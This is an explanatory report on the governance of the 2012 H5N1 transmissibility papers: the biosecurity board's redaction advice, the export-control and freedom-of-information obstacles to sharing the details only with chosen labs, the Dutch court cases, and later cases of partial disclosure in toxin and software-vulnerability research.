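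The board's members explained their reasoning in *Science* in January 2012, in an article that the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints along with the official statements. They judged the possible harm to be unusually large and greater than the benefit of full publication. Governments could start preparing for a pandemic without the methods, once they knew that the virus might become able to spread. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board worried about accidents as well as terrorism. Once the methods were public, other research groups might start making the viruses, and one could escape by mistake.

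The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, accepted the advice but could only pass it on as a request, because it had no power to stop publication. In 2005 it had asked another journal not to print a paper about terrorists poisoning the milk supply, and the journal had printed it anyway. This time the journals and the authors agreed. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing information to all responsible scientists who asked for it as part of their work. No system for doing this existed yet, so partial publication depended on the government creating one.

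### A pause in research and a meeting in Geneva

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the pause lasted about a year. In its contribution to *The fight over flu*, a set of comments on the dispute, Fouchier's group did not contest the board's advice but asked whether one country should dominate a decision that affected scientists and health officials everywhere.

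The WHO gave other countries a say on 16 and 17 February, when it brought 22 people to Geneva, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of each paper. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the findings. They preferred full publication, but only after a plan to explain the work to the public and a review of laboratory safety. They said the research pause should continue until both were complete.

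The Geneva participants gave two main reasons. They saw no practical way to limit access to the right people, and they noted that the methods were familiar enough for a knowledgeable scientist to work out the removed details. If the second point is right, redaction would have done little to stop skilled attackers or hinder skilled defenders, since both could have filled the gaps. It would mainly have kept the details from less capable readers, the people Casadevall had in mind.

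Most of those at the meeting were academic flu researchers, and their field stood to lose from restrictions. Imperiale, a virologist and member of the NSABB, thought this helped explain why they disagreed with the board, whose membership was more mixed (Imperiale 2012, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

### Why nobody built the restricted channel

The board's advice created a legal obstacle to its own plan. The US fundamental research exclusion exempts results from export controls only if scientists intend to publish them. Fouchier and Kawaoka reluctantly agreed to limited distribution. US and Dutch export controls then took effect, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a National Public Radio report.

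The missing details were also the kind of information that export controls cover. Orr, a biologist at the Commerce Department's export bureau, sets out the US position in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations* and cites the H5N1 work as a warning. Unpublished technology for developing, producing or manipulating a pathogen on the Commerce Control List is subject to control, and H5N1 was on the list.

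When the board met again in March 2012, the rules required the organisers to get special licences from the US and Dutch governments before the foreign experts could read the revised papers. The experts saw only paper copies, which they had to give back. A permanent service for laboratories around the world would have taken far more preparation than this two-day meeting.

Export law did not make such a service impossible, though, because it allowed sharing under licence, and both governments issued licences for the March meeting. They could perhaps have approved a long list of laboratories at once. But each government controlled its own researcher's details and could act at its own pace, and the Dutch kept their restrictions on Fouchier's paper after the Americans had lifted theirs.

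Freedom of information laws, which let citizens demand documents from public bodies, also made this difficult. Many of the laboratories that watch for new flu strains belong to governments, so once one of them held the details, anyone might be able to request them under that country's law. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board in March that these laws and the export rules made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly.

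Somebody would also have had to choose the recipients. The people with a good reason to see the details included public health laboratories, vaccine developers and other flu researchers, in rich and poor countries. Gottron and Shea list questions that the government would have had to answer:

- How would it assess future researchers as well as current ones?
- What penalty would stop a recipient from passing the details on?
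- What would happen when a recipient wanted to publish new work that built on the restricted part?

The last of these may be the hardest, because scientists who use a secret method must eventually reveal it or publish results that nobody outside the group can check.

Finally, nobody wanted to run the channel. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for sending out the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Another contribution to *The fight over flu* proposed that the WHO run it, since it already had a committee overseeing all smallpox research. Under this proposal, an international group of experts would approve risky studies, decide who could see the withheld parts and hold them to account, perhaps by letting them read papers only on a screen. Participants at the Geneva meeting thought that such a system might be useful one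 day, but that countries would first have to agree on security, access, governance and liability.

Journals were not an obvious substitute because their business is to distribute information. The editors of *Science* supported an international system to give access to people with a need to know. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of Kawaoka's paper. The assessment favoured full publication, and the journal's editors then concluded that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access in future.

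The government usually restricts research by classifying it, but classifying the details would have kept them from most of the foreign health officials they were supposed to help. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had co-written an influential report on risky research, also pointed out to Holtcamp that the United States can classify only American research, and one of the two laboratories was Dutch.

These problems would have combined if, for example, a government laboratory in Indonesia had asked for both sets of details to check samples from sick poultry. No office existed to receive the request, and somebody would have had to confirm that the laboratory was genuine and its computers secure. The laboratory would probably have needed an American licence for Kawaoka's details and a Dutch one for Fouchier's. Lawyers would have had to find out whether Indonesian law could force the laboratory to disclose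 the details. If a visiting scientist from a third country had then joined the team, the laboratory might have had to ask for permission again.

A restricted channel may still be workable. Gottron and Shea thought that enough federal investment might overcome the difficulties, noting that the government already ran restricted-access databases and vetted researchers who handled the most dangerous pathogens. But in early 2012 the government lacked the time to set up a channel. The NSABB had recommended in 2007 that the government develop ways to communicate sensitive research, including restricted publication, but little had happened, partly because scientists resisted new rules. By the time the board needed a channel, two finished papers were waiting and flu experts were calling the findings urgent.

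### The countries that supplied the viruses

Restricting the papers also threatened an agreement on sharing virus samples. Flu scientists depend on samples from the countries where new strains appear. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, the WHO's member states had adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It puts countries' duty to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic on an equal footing with recipients' duty to share the resulting benefits. It also requires laboratories that get samples through the WHO's network to work with scientists in the country of origin and give them credit.

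Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their samples through an older WHO network, before negotiations on the framework began, so its terms did not strictly bind them. The WHO nevertheless warned on 30 December 2011, ten days after the US announcement, that the research must not undermine the framework. In countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, a plan to redact the papers sounded like a plan to keep the results from them. These countries might stop sending samples, and everyone would know less about the virus, including the countries that had withheld the details for safety.

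The complaint was part of an older dispute over export controls. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reported criticism that the Australia Group's controls were arbitrary and unfair, and arguments that they may conflict with treaties requiring countries to share technology and the benefits of biological samples. From this point of view, a channel in which the US government chose the recipients would have repeated the unfairness on a smaller scale.

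A country that supplied a virus has a good claim to learn what researchers found in it, but meeting that claim does not require open publication. A restricted channel could have met it by serving the supplying countries first, without giving the methods to everyone else. This would still have required the US and Dutch governments to send controlled technology to the countries where the virus was spreading, whether or not they considered them close partners. The sample-sharing agreement therefore made it harder to choose recipients, since leaving out a supplier might offend it and including every supplier would raise the risk of a leak.

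### The votes of March 2012

On 29 February, Anthony Fauci, the head of the NIH institute that had funded the research, announced that the government would ask the board to review the papers again (*Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*, The Scientist). The board met at the NIH on 29 and 30 March. Its members spent two hours reading revised manuscripts, questioned both authors and heard a classified security briefing. Collins also explained the obstacles to selective sharing.

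The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 that Fouchier should communicate his data, methods and conclusions after making some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, since neither virus seemed both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation.

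The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's virus spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the strain it came from, so the paper gave immediate help to anyone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the paper's benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and a search for the changes found in the laboratory could distract from more important ones. They considered existing surveillance too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

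Even the majority did not want everything published. The board said Fouchier should leave out any additional information that would help someone build a virus that was both lethal and transmissible. It also said the need for a way to share sensitive findings selectively "has never been more apparent", and all members, including the dissenters, agreed that such a system was essential.

The government accepted the advice in April. Collins (2012) wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information had clear value for public health and had to reach those who could use it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after a separate dispute over Dutch export licensing.

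### What changed the board's mind

The people involved gave different explanations for the board's decision. Keim, the acting chair, denied that the board had reversed itself and credited new confidential information about the benefits of the research, according to KFF Health News' *Discussion Of NSABB Recommendation To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Studies To Continue*. Kawaoka thought the members had come to understand the public health value better. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had opposed funding the experiments at all, considered the decision practical. He said much of the information was already public and the rest would probably have leaked.

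Imperiale put more weight on the lack of a channel for sharing the details only with those who needed them. In December the board had believed that the government could do this, but he told National Public Radio that officials said in March that legal and security problems made it impossible. That left the board with a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he described this choice as a major factor in the new recommendation. Berns gave much the same account.

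NSABB's later report, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), gives a slightly different account of the March briefing, in which officials said they had not yet identified a mechanism but were still exploring one. In practice this may have made little difference, since the members had to vote that week. But a channel that is merely late would justify delaying a paper, whereas if there can never be one, the only choices are to publish in full or not at all.

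In separate votes, the board was unanimous for publishing Kawaoka's paper but divided over Fouchier's. Neither paper had a restricted channel, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference. The members must also have been judging the viruses, and Kawaoka's was clearly the milder. On Fouchier's paper, the lack of a channel may well have decided the result. Keim said that even the 12 who voted to publish it were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was, and he and several others at the NSABB said they would still have preferred controlled access for the papers. If just three of the 12 had voted for controlled access instead, full publication would have lost its majority.

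New facts therefore probably explain most of the change of position on Kawaoka's paper, and having to choose between full publication and none probably explains a good part of the change on Fouchier's. This is hard to see in the official findings, which list the reasons for publication without ranking them and treat the lack of a channel for sharing withheld details as a problem for the future.

### Osterholm's objections and the reply

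Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. In April he sent the NIH a six-page letter, which soon leaked, arguing that officials had planned the March meeting in a way that would produce its result. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. CIDRAP News belongs to the research centre that Osterholm directed, but it reported the NIH's reply at length.

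Osterholm said he was not alleging a sinister motive, but he thought officials cared more about getting the government out of a difficult position than about carefully weighing risks and benefits. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so restrictions would affect them too. The board heard from nobody who did front-line surveillance. Specialists at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change their work without major new resources. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, and complained that it ignored careless scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a result that was not in his manuscript, and Osterholm expected it to raise the same questions again.

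CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes a letter in which Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, answered Osterholm point by point. She wrote that the members had received a draft agenda on 21 March, that her staff could find no comments from him, and that he had not suggested other experts to the NIH. According to her letter, officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had covered surveillance, and many members had told her that the security briefing was thorough. She also said that the board was judging revised papers and new data, not reconsidering its earlier advice.

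Patterson's reply is convincing on whether Osterholm used his chance to shape the meeting, but weaker on whether the board heard enough disinterested evidence. She pointed out that the members were themselves experts chosen for their impartiality, but many depended on grants from the NIH, which had funded the flu research. Imperiale admitted that the thought of going against his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience in favouring publication of both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would punish members for their votes "preposterous". David Relman, another dissenter, also found the process unbalanced and said he had too little time to assess some of the new data.

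### After publication

The dispute rested on predictions that the papers would help someone cause harm and that they would help health officials spot a coming pandemic. There is little evidence on either. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Fuller Story of H5N1 Mutations Studies Now Publicly Available* (2012), a commentary in the special issue of *Science* that carried Fouchier's paper argued that media coverage had exaggerated the danger. But the commentary was published too early for anyone to know what readers would do with the methods. A March 2013 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* still treated both misuse and better surveillance as possibilities on which experts disagreed.

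An attack with an engineered flu virus was unlikely in any given year, so even a long period without one would be weak evidence that publication was safe. Laboratory accidents are more common, and in 2014 US government laboratories reported several, including one in which H5N1 contaminated samples of a milder bird flu. As Epstein notes, those incidents did not involve viruses that scientists had modified to make them more dangerous, so we can learn little from them about the effect of the two papers. Showing that publication improved surveillance would require a case in which officials used the published details to recognise a threat, and a reason to think that private sharing would not have worked as well.

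The effect on US research policy is easier to trace. The NIH had paid for both projects but did not recognise the risk until the papers were submitted. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government released a policy requiring its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The NIH checked 785 projects and found 10 that raised serious concern, seven of them on influenza. Under the policy, an agency that cannot reduce the risk in other ways may ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop funding it. Gottron and Shea warned that a project could lose its exemption from export controls if review before publication was compulsory, so the policy could create the same legal problem as the H5N1 papers did.

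In November 2012 the NSABB suggested four signs that an H5N1 study might need something other than ordinary publication:

- The new strain could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines and other countermeasures are inadequate.
- Misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials.

It still found no mechanism between open publication and heavy restriction such as classification.

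In February 2013 the government adopted a stricter test for funding experiments that might make H5N1 spread between mammals. One of its seven conditions was that scientists must expect to share the results broadly. The government would therefore not need a restricted channel, because it would not fund work that required one. But officials would have to predict what an experiment will find, and they often cannot. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers looking for a way to control pests accidentally made a mouse virus that overcame vaccination, which raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox.

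## The Dutch export licence for the H5N1 paper and the court rulings, 2012 to 2015

By late April 2012 the US government had accepted that both bird flu papers could be published. But Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, and the Dutch government maintained that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington. He received one three days after applying. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed the licence, but two rulings left the question open.

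### How a manuscript became an export

The Dutch government relied on Regulation 428/2009, which set common rules for dual-use exports from the European Union and left each member state to issue its own licences. The biological entries in the regulation's annex of controlled items follow the lists of the Australia Group, which agreed in 2002 to control transfers of knowledge as well as goods (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). Emailing controlled technology outside the EU is an export, much as it is under US rules. The annex covers highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and technology related to them, so a paper on how to make a new H5N1 strain could need a licence.

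No European government had ever required a licence for a scientific manuscript. In the presentation *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), Van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on Dutch biosecurity policy, recalls that the American dispute surprised the government and that an export licence seemed to be the only instrument available. Ministers later confirmed in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that refusing a licence was the government's only legal means of preventing publication (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2015).

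CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) describes how the licence requirement became public. On 7 March 2012 Edith Schippers, the health minister, told parliament in a letter that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU needed an export licence. The government had already issued one in February, under strict conditions, so that a small group of health experts could see the details at the World Health Organization's meeting in Geneva. Two days after the letter, a newspaper reported that Henk Bleker, who was responsible for foreign trade, thought he could keep the "recipe" out of print by refusing a licence.

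Members of parliament disagreed about what he should do when they debated the matter on 8 March (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). A Christian Democrat complained that nobody had asked beforehand whether such research should be done at all. A member of the Party for Freedom wanted to wait for advice from security experts, because she thought virologists had dominated the Geneva meeting. A Socialist wanted full publication, arguing that making and spreading such a virus took specialist skills and that terrorists had easier methods.

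### Refusal and a licence under protest

Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. In mid-April he said he would send the manuscript to *Science* without one, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He reasoned that the First Amendment allowed the journal to print whatever it received, so the Dutch government could do nothing once the paper had arrived. Even if he was right about the journal, this would not have protected him, because the offence was sending the manuscript. A ministry spokeswoman said the maximum penalty, for deliberate or severely negligent violations, was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier also said he did not want to create a precedent for licensing scientific papers.

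On 23 April about thirty experts in health, science, security and non-proliferation discussed the paper at a closed meeting held by the government in The Hague. According to a government letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the meeting was not meant to produce conclusions or recommendations. Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, under protest, and Bleker granted it without conditions on 27 April. In his letter informing parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) mentioned only two considerations: the favourable advice of the American biosecurity board and the US government's decision to follow it. A ministry statement added that he had weighed freedom of research, health and safety. Neither document explains how he weighed them, so it is hard to tell how independent the Dutch assessment was.

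Export licensing was also hard to apply to publication. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, the fullest account of the case from an export control perspective, points out that officials normally ask who the exporter is, who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The Dutch treated Fouchier as the exporter, since an author can withdraw a paper before it appears, and listed the end use as journal publication. But officials could not vet the recipients, who included everyone able to read *Science*.

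### The two exemptions

Erasmus lodged a formal objection, which the government rejected in December 2012, and then took the case to the district court in Haarlem. Both sides agreed that H5N1 was on the list and that the regulation controlled technology related to it, but they disagreed about two exemptions.

The first covers "basic scientific research", which the regulation defines as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The second covers information "in the public domain", meaning information that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

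Fouchier's side argued that his team's work was basic research because it aimed to understand the genetic principles that govern how flu spreads through the air. It also argued that the paper contained nothing secret. Scientists had first published the techniques for modifying flu viruses in 2000 and had already identified the mutations in the viruses behind twentieth-century pandemics. The team had only used this public knowledge systematically.

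The Dutch foreign ministry replied that even if the overall aim was general, the individual experiments had practical objectives. Fouchier's paper showed which mutations would make the virus spread through the air, and a companion paper showed which wild strains were already close to having them. The techniques were already known, but the ministry took the journal's willingness to publish the results as evidence that the results were new.

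### The ruling of September 2013

On 20 September 2013 the district court ruled for the government on both exemptions. It reasoned that judges should read any exemption narrowly because the regulation was meant above all to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It considered making a flu strain that could spread between mammals a practical goal, so the work went beyond basic research. The court rejected the public domain exemption because, although the methods were familiar, it found that the team's own steps and choices had led to an entirely new result.

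The court also relied on UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which requires every country to maintain effective controls, including export controls, against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The court held that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because that would undermine the state's duty under the resolution. Kanetake, in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, notes that the resolution is aimed at "non-state actors", a term broad enough to include companies and research institutes as well as terrorists. The resolution gives a good reason for letting someone other than the researchers decide whether their work is basic, but it does not define basic research, so it cannot show that this experiment was applied.

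The finding on the public domain is the stronger of the two. The definition covers information that people have already made available, which a new result is not until it is published, so an author cannot rely on this exemption for the novel part of a first publication, even if the techniques are well known.

The finding on basic research is harder to defend. The definition expressly includes experimental work, yet nearly every laboratory experiment has a practical objective in the narrow sense that somebody is trying to make something happen. Charatsis traces the definition's wording to the *Frascati Manual*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's guide to research statistics. The manual divides basic research into "pure" and "oriented". Oriented research seeks general knowledge in the expectation that it will help with present or future problems, which fairly describes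 a study of how bird flu might become a pandemic. The EU regulation did not adopt this distinction, and the court did not refer to the manual by name.

However, Fouchier had weakened his case by describing the study both as basic research and as practically useful for surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. Scientists have good reason to emphasise practical uses when they apply for funding, and Enemark warns that they might describe the same project as applied research to win a grant and as basic research to avoid export controls.

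The judges accepted that licensing could delay papers or restrict access to the most sensitive findings, but gave priority to monitoring. Erasmus had also argued that no other EU country would require a licence for such a paper, which would put Dutch scientists at a disadvantage. The court dismissed this as hypothetical.

### Fouchier's objections

Fouchier told a Dutch newspaper that he was "stunned", according to DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). In CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), he objected that the regulation applied throughout the EU, so hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits. He also thought the list was a poor guide to biological weapons. It omitted H7N9, a bird flu strain that had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43. He and other scientists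 were planning experiments that might make H7N9 more transmissible, and he could publish that work without a licence.

Lists of organisms raised a similar problem with the virus that causes COVID-19. Millett and Rutten (2020) found in *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls* that the virus's status under the lists was ambiguous, and they suggested controls based on genetic sequence, disease or biological function instead. In comments to CIDRAP News, Andrew Pekosz, an American virologist, objected that export licences were meant for tangible things on a list. He was wrong about the law, because the regulation expressly covered technology, but his objection shows how little scientists expected the rule to apply to their papers.

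The European Society for Virology wrote to the president of the European Commission about the likely delays. It estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. However, the Dutch foreign ministry received no licence applications for scientific publications in 2014 or 2015, according to Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research*. Most authors may have concluded that their work was basic research, or may never have considered the question. Either way, the government does not seem to have enforced the court's narrow reading across the field.

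### The appeal that settled nothing

Erasmus appealed in November 2013. The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam ruled on 18 June 2015 and published the judgment online in July, which is why some accounts give the later date. The court found the appeal unfounded but also annulled the district court's ruling.

The judges reasoned that a court can hear a complaint only if winning would leave the complainant better off. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it with no conditions, and his paper had appeared. His only loss was legal fees, and he could not ask for a ruling just because it might matter in future cases. The government should therefore have refused to consider the original objection, and the district court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the paper had needed a licence.

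Fouchier applied under protest, which got his paper published but lost him the chance to challenge the rule in court. In a 2015 interview for Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, van der Bruggen said that scientists and lawyers generally thought a licence was still necessary. He said that anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement should go to court before applying, or after a refusal. Going to court before applying would delay a paper for years, and there would be no refusal to challenge if the government granted every application. Publishing without a licence would risk prosecution.

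Ministers thought the outcome left their system intact. In October 2015, Schippers told a member of parliament in reply to written questions that researchers must check before publishing whether they need an export licence, but that export control did not amount to a ban on publication (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Van der Bruggen, by contrast, saw a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for licensing papers.

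The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed an independent committee that could advise researchers early in a project. The cabinet agreed that a licence decision comes too late, because the work is already finished by then. But it declined to create the committee and referred researchers to their own institutions' safety officers, a national biosecurity office and the foreign ministry. An academy official doubted that foreign ministry staff would be fully up to date on virus mutations.

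Enemark thought the regulation gave governments too few choices, since they could only refuse a licence or allow full publication. He proposed a permit for "targeted export". A journal would first have the paper reviewed. If the government then found publication too risky, the author would list scientists abroad who could receive the full text, and the government would also send it to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Dutch had already licensed disclosure to a few experts in Geneva, so the regulation evidently allowed some restricted sharing.

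### The rule since 2021

Regulation 2021/821 replaced the 2009 regulation in September 2021. It kept both exemptions and the same definition of basic scientific research, so it did not settle the question the Amsterdam court had left open. In the same month the European Commission recommended that universities and research institutes set up internal checks for work involving controlled items. The recommendation is not binding and cannot change the scope of an exemption. Britain kept its own version of the 2009 regulation when it left the EU, and its government's export guidance for academics explains the same two exemptions. No later court ruling seems to have tested either exemption on a scientific paper.

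Brexit changed what counts as an export. In 2012 a Dutch scientist could send a manuscript to *Nature* in London without it leaving the EU. Van der Bruggen thought publishing inside the EU would formally need no licence, although an online paper might need one because it spreads around the world within minutes. London is now outside the EU, so even emailing the manuscript to the journal could be an export.

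### One manuscript under two tests

The US and EU exemptions both protect open science, but under different conditions. The US rules, the EAR, exempt both basic and applied research if the authors intend to publish it and are free to do so. The EU exemption for basic research depends on the purpose of the work and doesn't require publication. The *Frascati Manual* notes that governments occasionally classify basic research.

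The table applies each test to unpublished findings about a listed pathogen. It leaves out the separate rules on embargoed countries and known weapons programmes.

| Aim of the work | Authors' plan | Under the EAR | Under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Publish everything | Exempt | Exempt |
| Practical | Publish everything | Exempt | May need a licence |
| Basic | Share details only with chosen laboratories | May need a licence | Exempt |
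| Practical | Share details only with chosen laboratories | May need a licence | May need a licence |

On the district court's reading, Fouchier's paper belongs in the second row. If a team in Wisconsin had written the same manuscript, with the same methods and no restrictions on publication, it could have emailed the paper to a journal abroad without an export licence, but Fouchier needed one to send it from Rotterdam. If the work was basic research, as Fouchier argued, his paper belongs in the first row and neither country could require a licence.

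The third row matters most for scientists who want to be cautious. Suppose laboratories in Wisconsin and Rotterdam make a joint discovery that everyone accepts is basic research, and agree to show the dangerous details only to five trusted groups in Japan. The Dutch laboratory could send its own account under the EU exemption, while the American laboratory might need a licence to send the same details.

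## Later attempts to share a finding while holding back its details, 2013 to 2025

Officials never opened the restricted channel for the H5N1 papers, but they had only a few months to build it. Later cases tested the idea under easier conditions. In 2013 a team in California withheld a gene sequence until it was clear that doctors had a treatment. From 2023 a team led by Microsoft withheld its evidence of a gap in DNA screening until companies had closed it, and the team still restricts the riskiest files. Computer security researchers had shared flaws privately for years, but a new export control made it unclear whether they could keep doing so across borders.

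### A power that no agency reported using

The March 2012 US policy on dangerous pathogens let funding agencies ask scientists for voluntary redaction. In 2017 the National Academies, citing the White House science office, reported that no department or agency had reported using this option for any project.

Perhaps no project needed redaction. Agencies could also agree with researchers on when and where to publish. But redaction was unattractive in any case, because the government still had no way to pass the missing details to people who needed them. The government had also weakened the NSABB, which might have advised on the next hard case. In April 2012, weeks after the board voted on the flu papers, a new charter removed its role of reviewing particular experiments.

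The National Academies committee also clarified that US freedom of information law, one of the obstacles from 2012, applies to data that a federal agency holds but doesn't oblige the agency to collect data that researchers have kept. A channel run outside government would therefore avoid this obstacle, unlike an official one.

Later policy focused on which experiments the government should fund. In 2014 the government required universities to conduct their own reviews of risky projects, and after that summer's laboratory accidents it paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In January 2017 the White House recommended that agencies review such projects before funding them and apply the 2012 options for publication, including voluntary redaction. The pause ended that December. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies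 to suspend or review such work again.

A stricter policy followed in the summer of 2026. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American debate, the policy covers all pathogens instead of only those on a list. It bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including the re-creation of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. An independent board takes over reviews from the funding agencies, which had 120 days to issue detailed guidance. Violators can lose federal life science funding for five years. A funding ban can prevent some dangerous findings but does not help a scientist who already has one. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thought the wording was so unclear that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

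### A botulinum toxin without its gene sequence

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by scientists at California's health department, who had found an unusual botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxins cause a paralysing illness and are among the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat patients with antitoxins, each of which works against particular types. The team reported that existing antitoxins did not work well against this toxin and called it type H, the first new type in about forty years.

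After consulting several US government agencies, the team left out the toxin's gene sequence. The journal waived its usual rule that sequences be deposited in a public database. The team planned to release the sequence once an effective antitoxin was available. Until then, readers could learn that the toxin existed and how the team had identified it, but only a few laboratories could examine the strain.

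Scientists at those laboratories found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it. The sequence became public around the end of 2014, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its full antitoxin results in 2015.

The arrangement was much simpler than the one planned for H5N1. The scientists withheld a single item, one country's officials advised on it, and everyone knew what would end the restriction. Export law seems to have played little part. Botulinum toxins are on the Commerce Control List, so sending unpublished production technology abroad could have required a licence, but the scientists who settled the question worked in the United States.

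The case for withholding the sequence rested on the claim that no antitoxin worked, but outsiders could not easily check that claim without the sequence or the strain. If more laboratories had received them in 2013, the restriction might have ended sooner. A team that withholds data because of an alarming result therefore has a particular duty to let someone else test the result quickly.

### The export control on intrusion software

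Someone who finds a flaw in a computer program usually tells its maker privately, often with code that proves the flaw is real. The maker repairs the flaw, and the finder then publishes. The finder and the maker are often in different countries, as are the specialists who coordinate repairs when many products share a flaw.

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (then 41) that agree on export control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods, added controls related to "intrusion software". The group was responding to reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Its lists have no legal force in a country until that country's government adopts them.

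The new entry defined intrusion software, roughly, as software designed to escape detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to take or change data or make the device follow outside instructions. It controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the intrusion software itself, so a dissident who carried an infected phone across a border would not be an exporter.

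Security researchers objected to the control on technology because code that proves a flaw is real often has to defeat a protection, and explaining how to write that code could count as technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a US version that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. An American might then have needed a licence to explain to a manufacturer in Germany what was wrong with its product. A company with engineers of several nationalities might have needed one for a conversation in its own office, because of the rule on deemed exports. Google said it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

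As with withheld research results, the law favoured full disclosure over a private warning to the manufacturer, although a private warning helps criminals far less.

BIS received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile, and did not adopt the proposal. But other members of the group, including Japan, had already put the control into their own law. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard (HP) withdrew as sponsor of a Pwn2Own phone-hacking contest planned for Tokyo that November. At Pwn2Own contests, researchers break into devices in front of an audience and hand their methods to the sponsor, which pays them and passes the details to the manufacturers. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the new rules. HP's contest team blamed the difficulty of getting licences in real time.

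The withdrawal is good evidence that the control discouraged sharing, but it doesn't show that any government meant to stop sharing. Japan had not refused HP a licence. HP decided that the cost of complying and the risk of getting it wrong were too high, even though it had more money for legal advice than almost any independent researcher.

### Exemptions for people who repair flaws

The United States reopened negotiations with the other members and included security specialists in its delegation. In December 2017 the group agreed that the control on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, so that it can be resolved. Cyber incident response covers exchanging necessary information about an attack with the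 people responsible for dealing with it.

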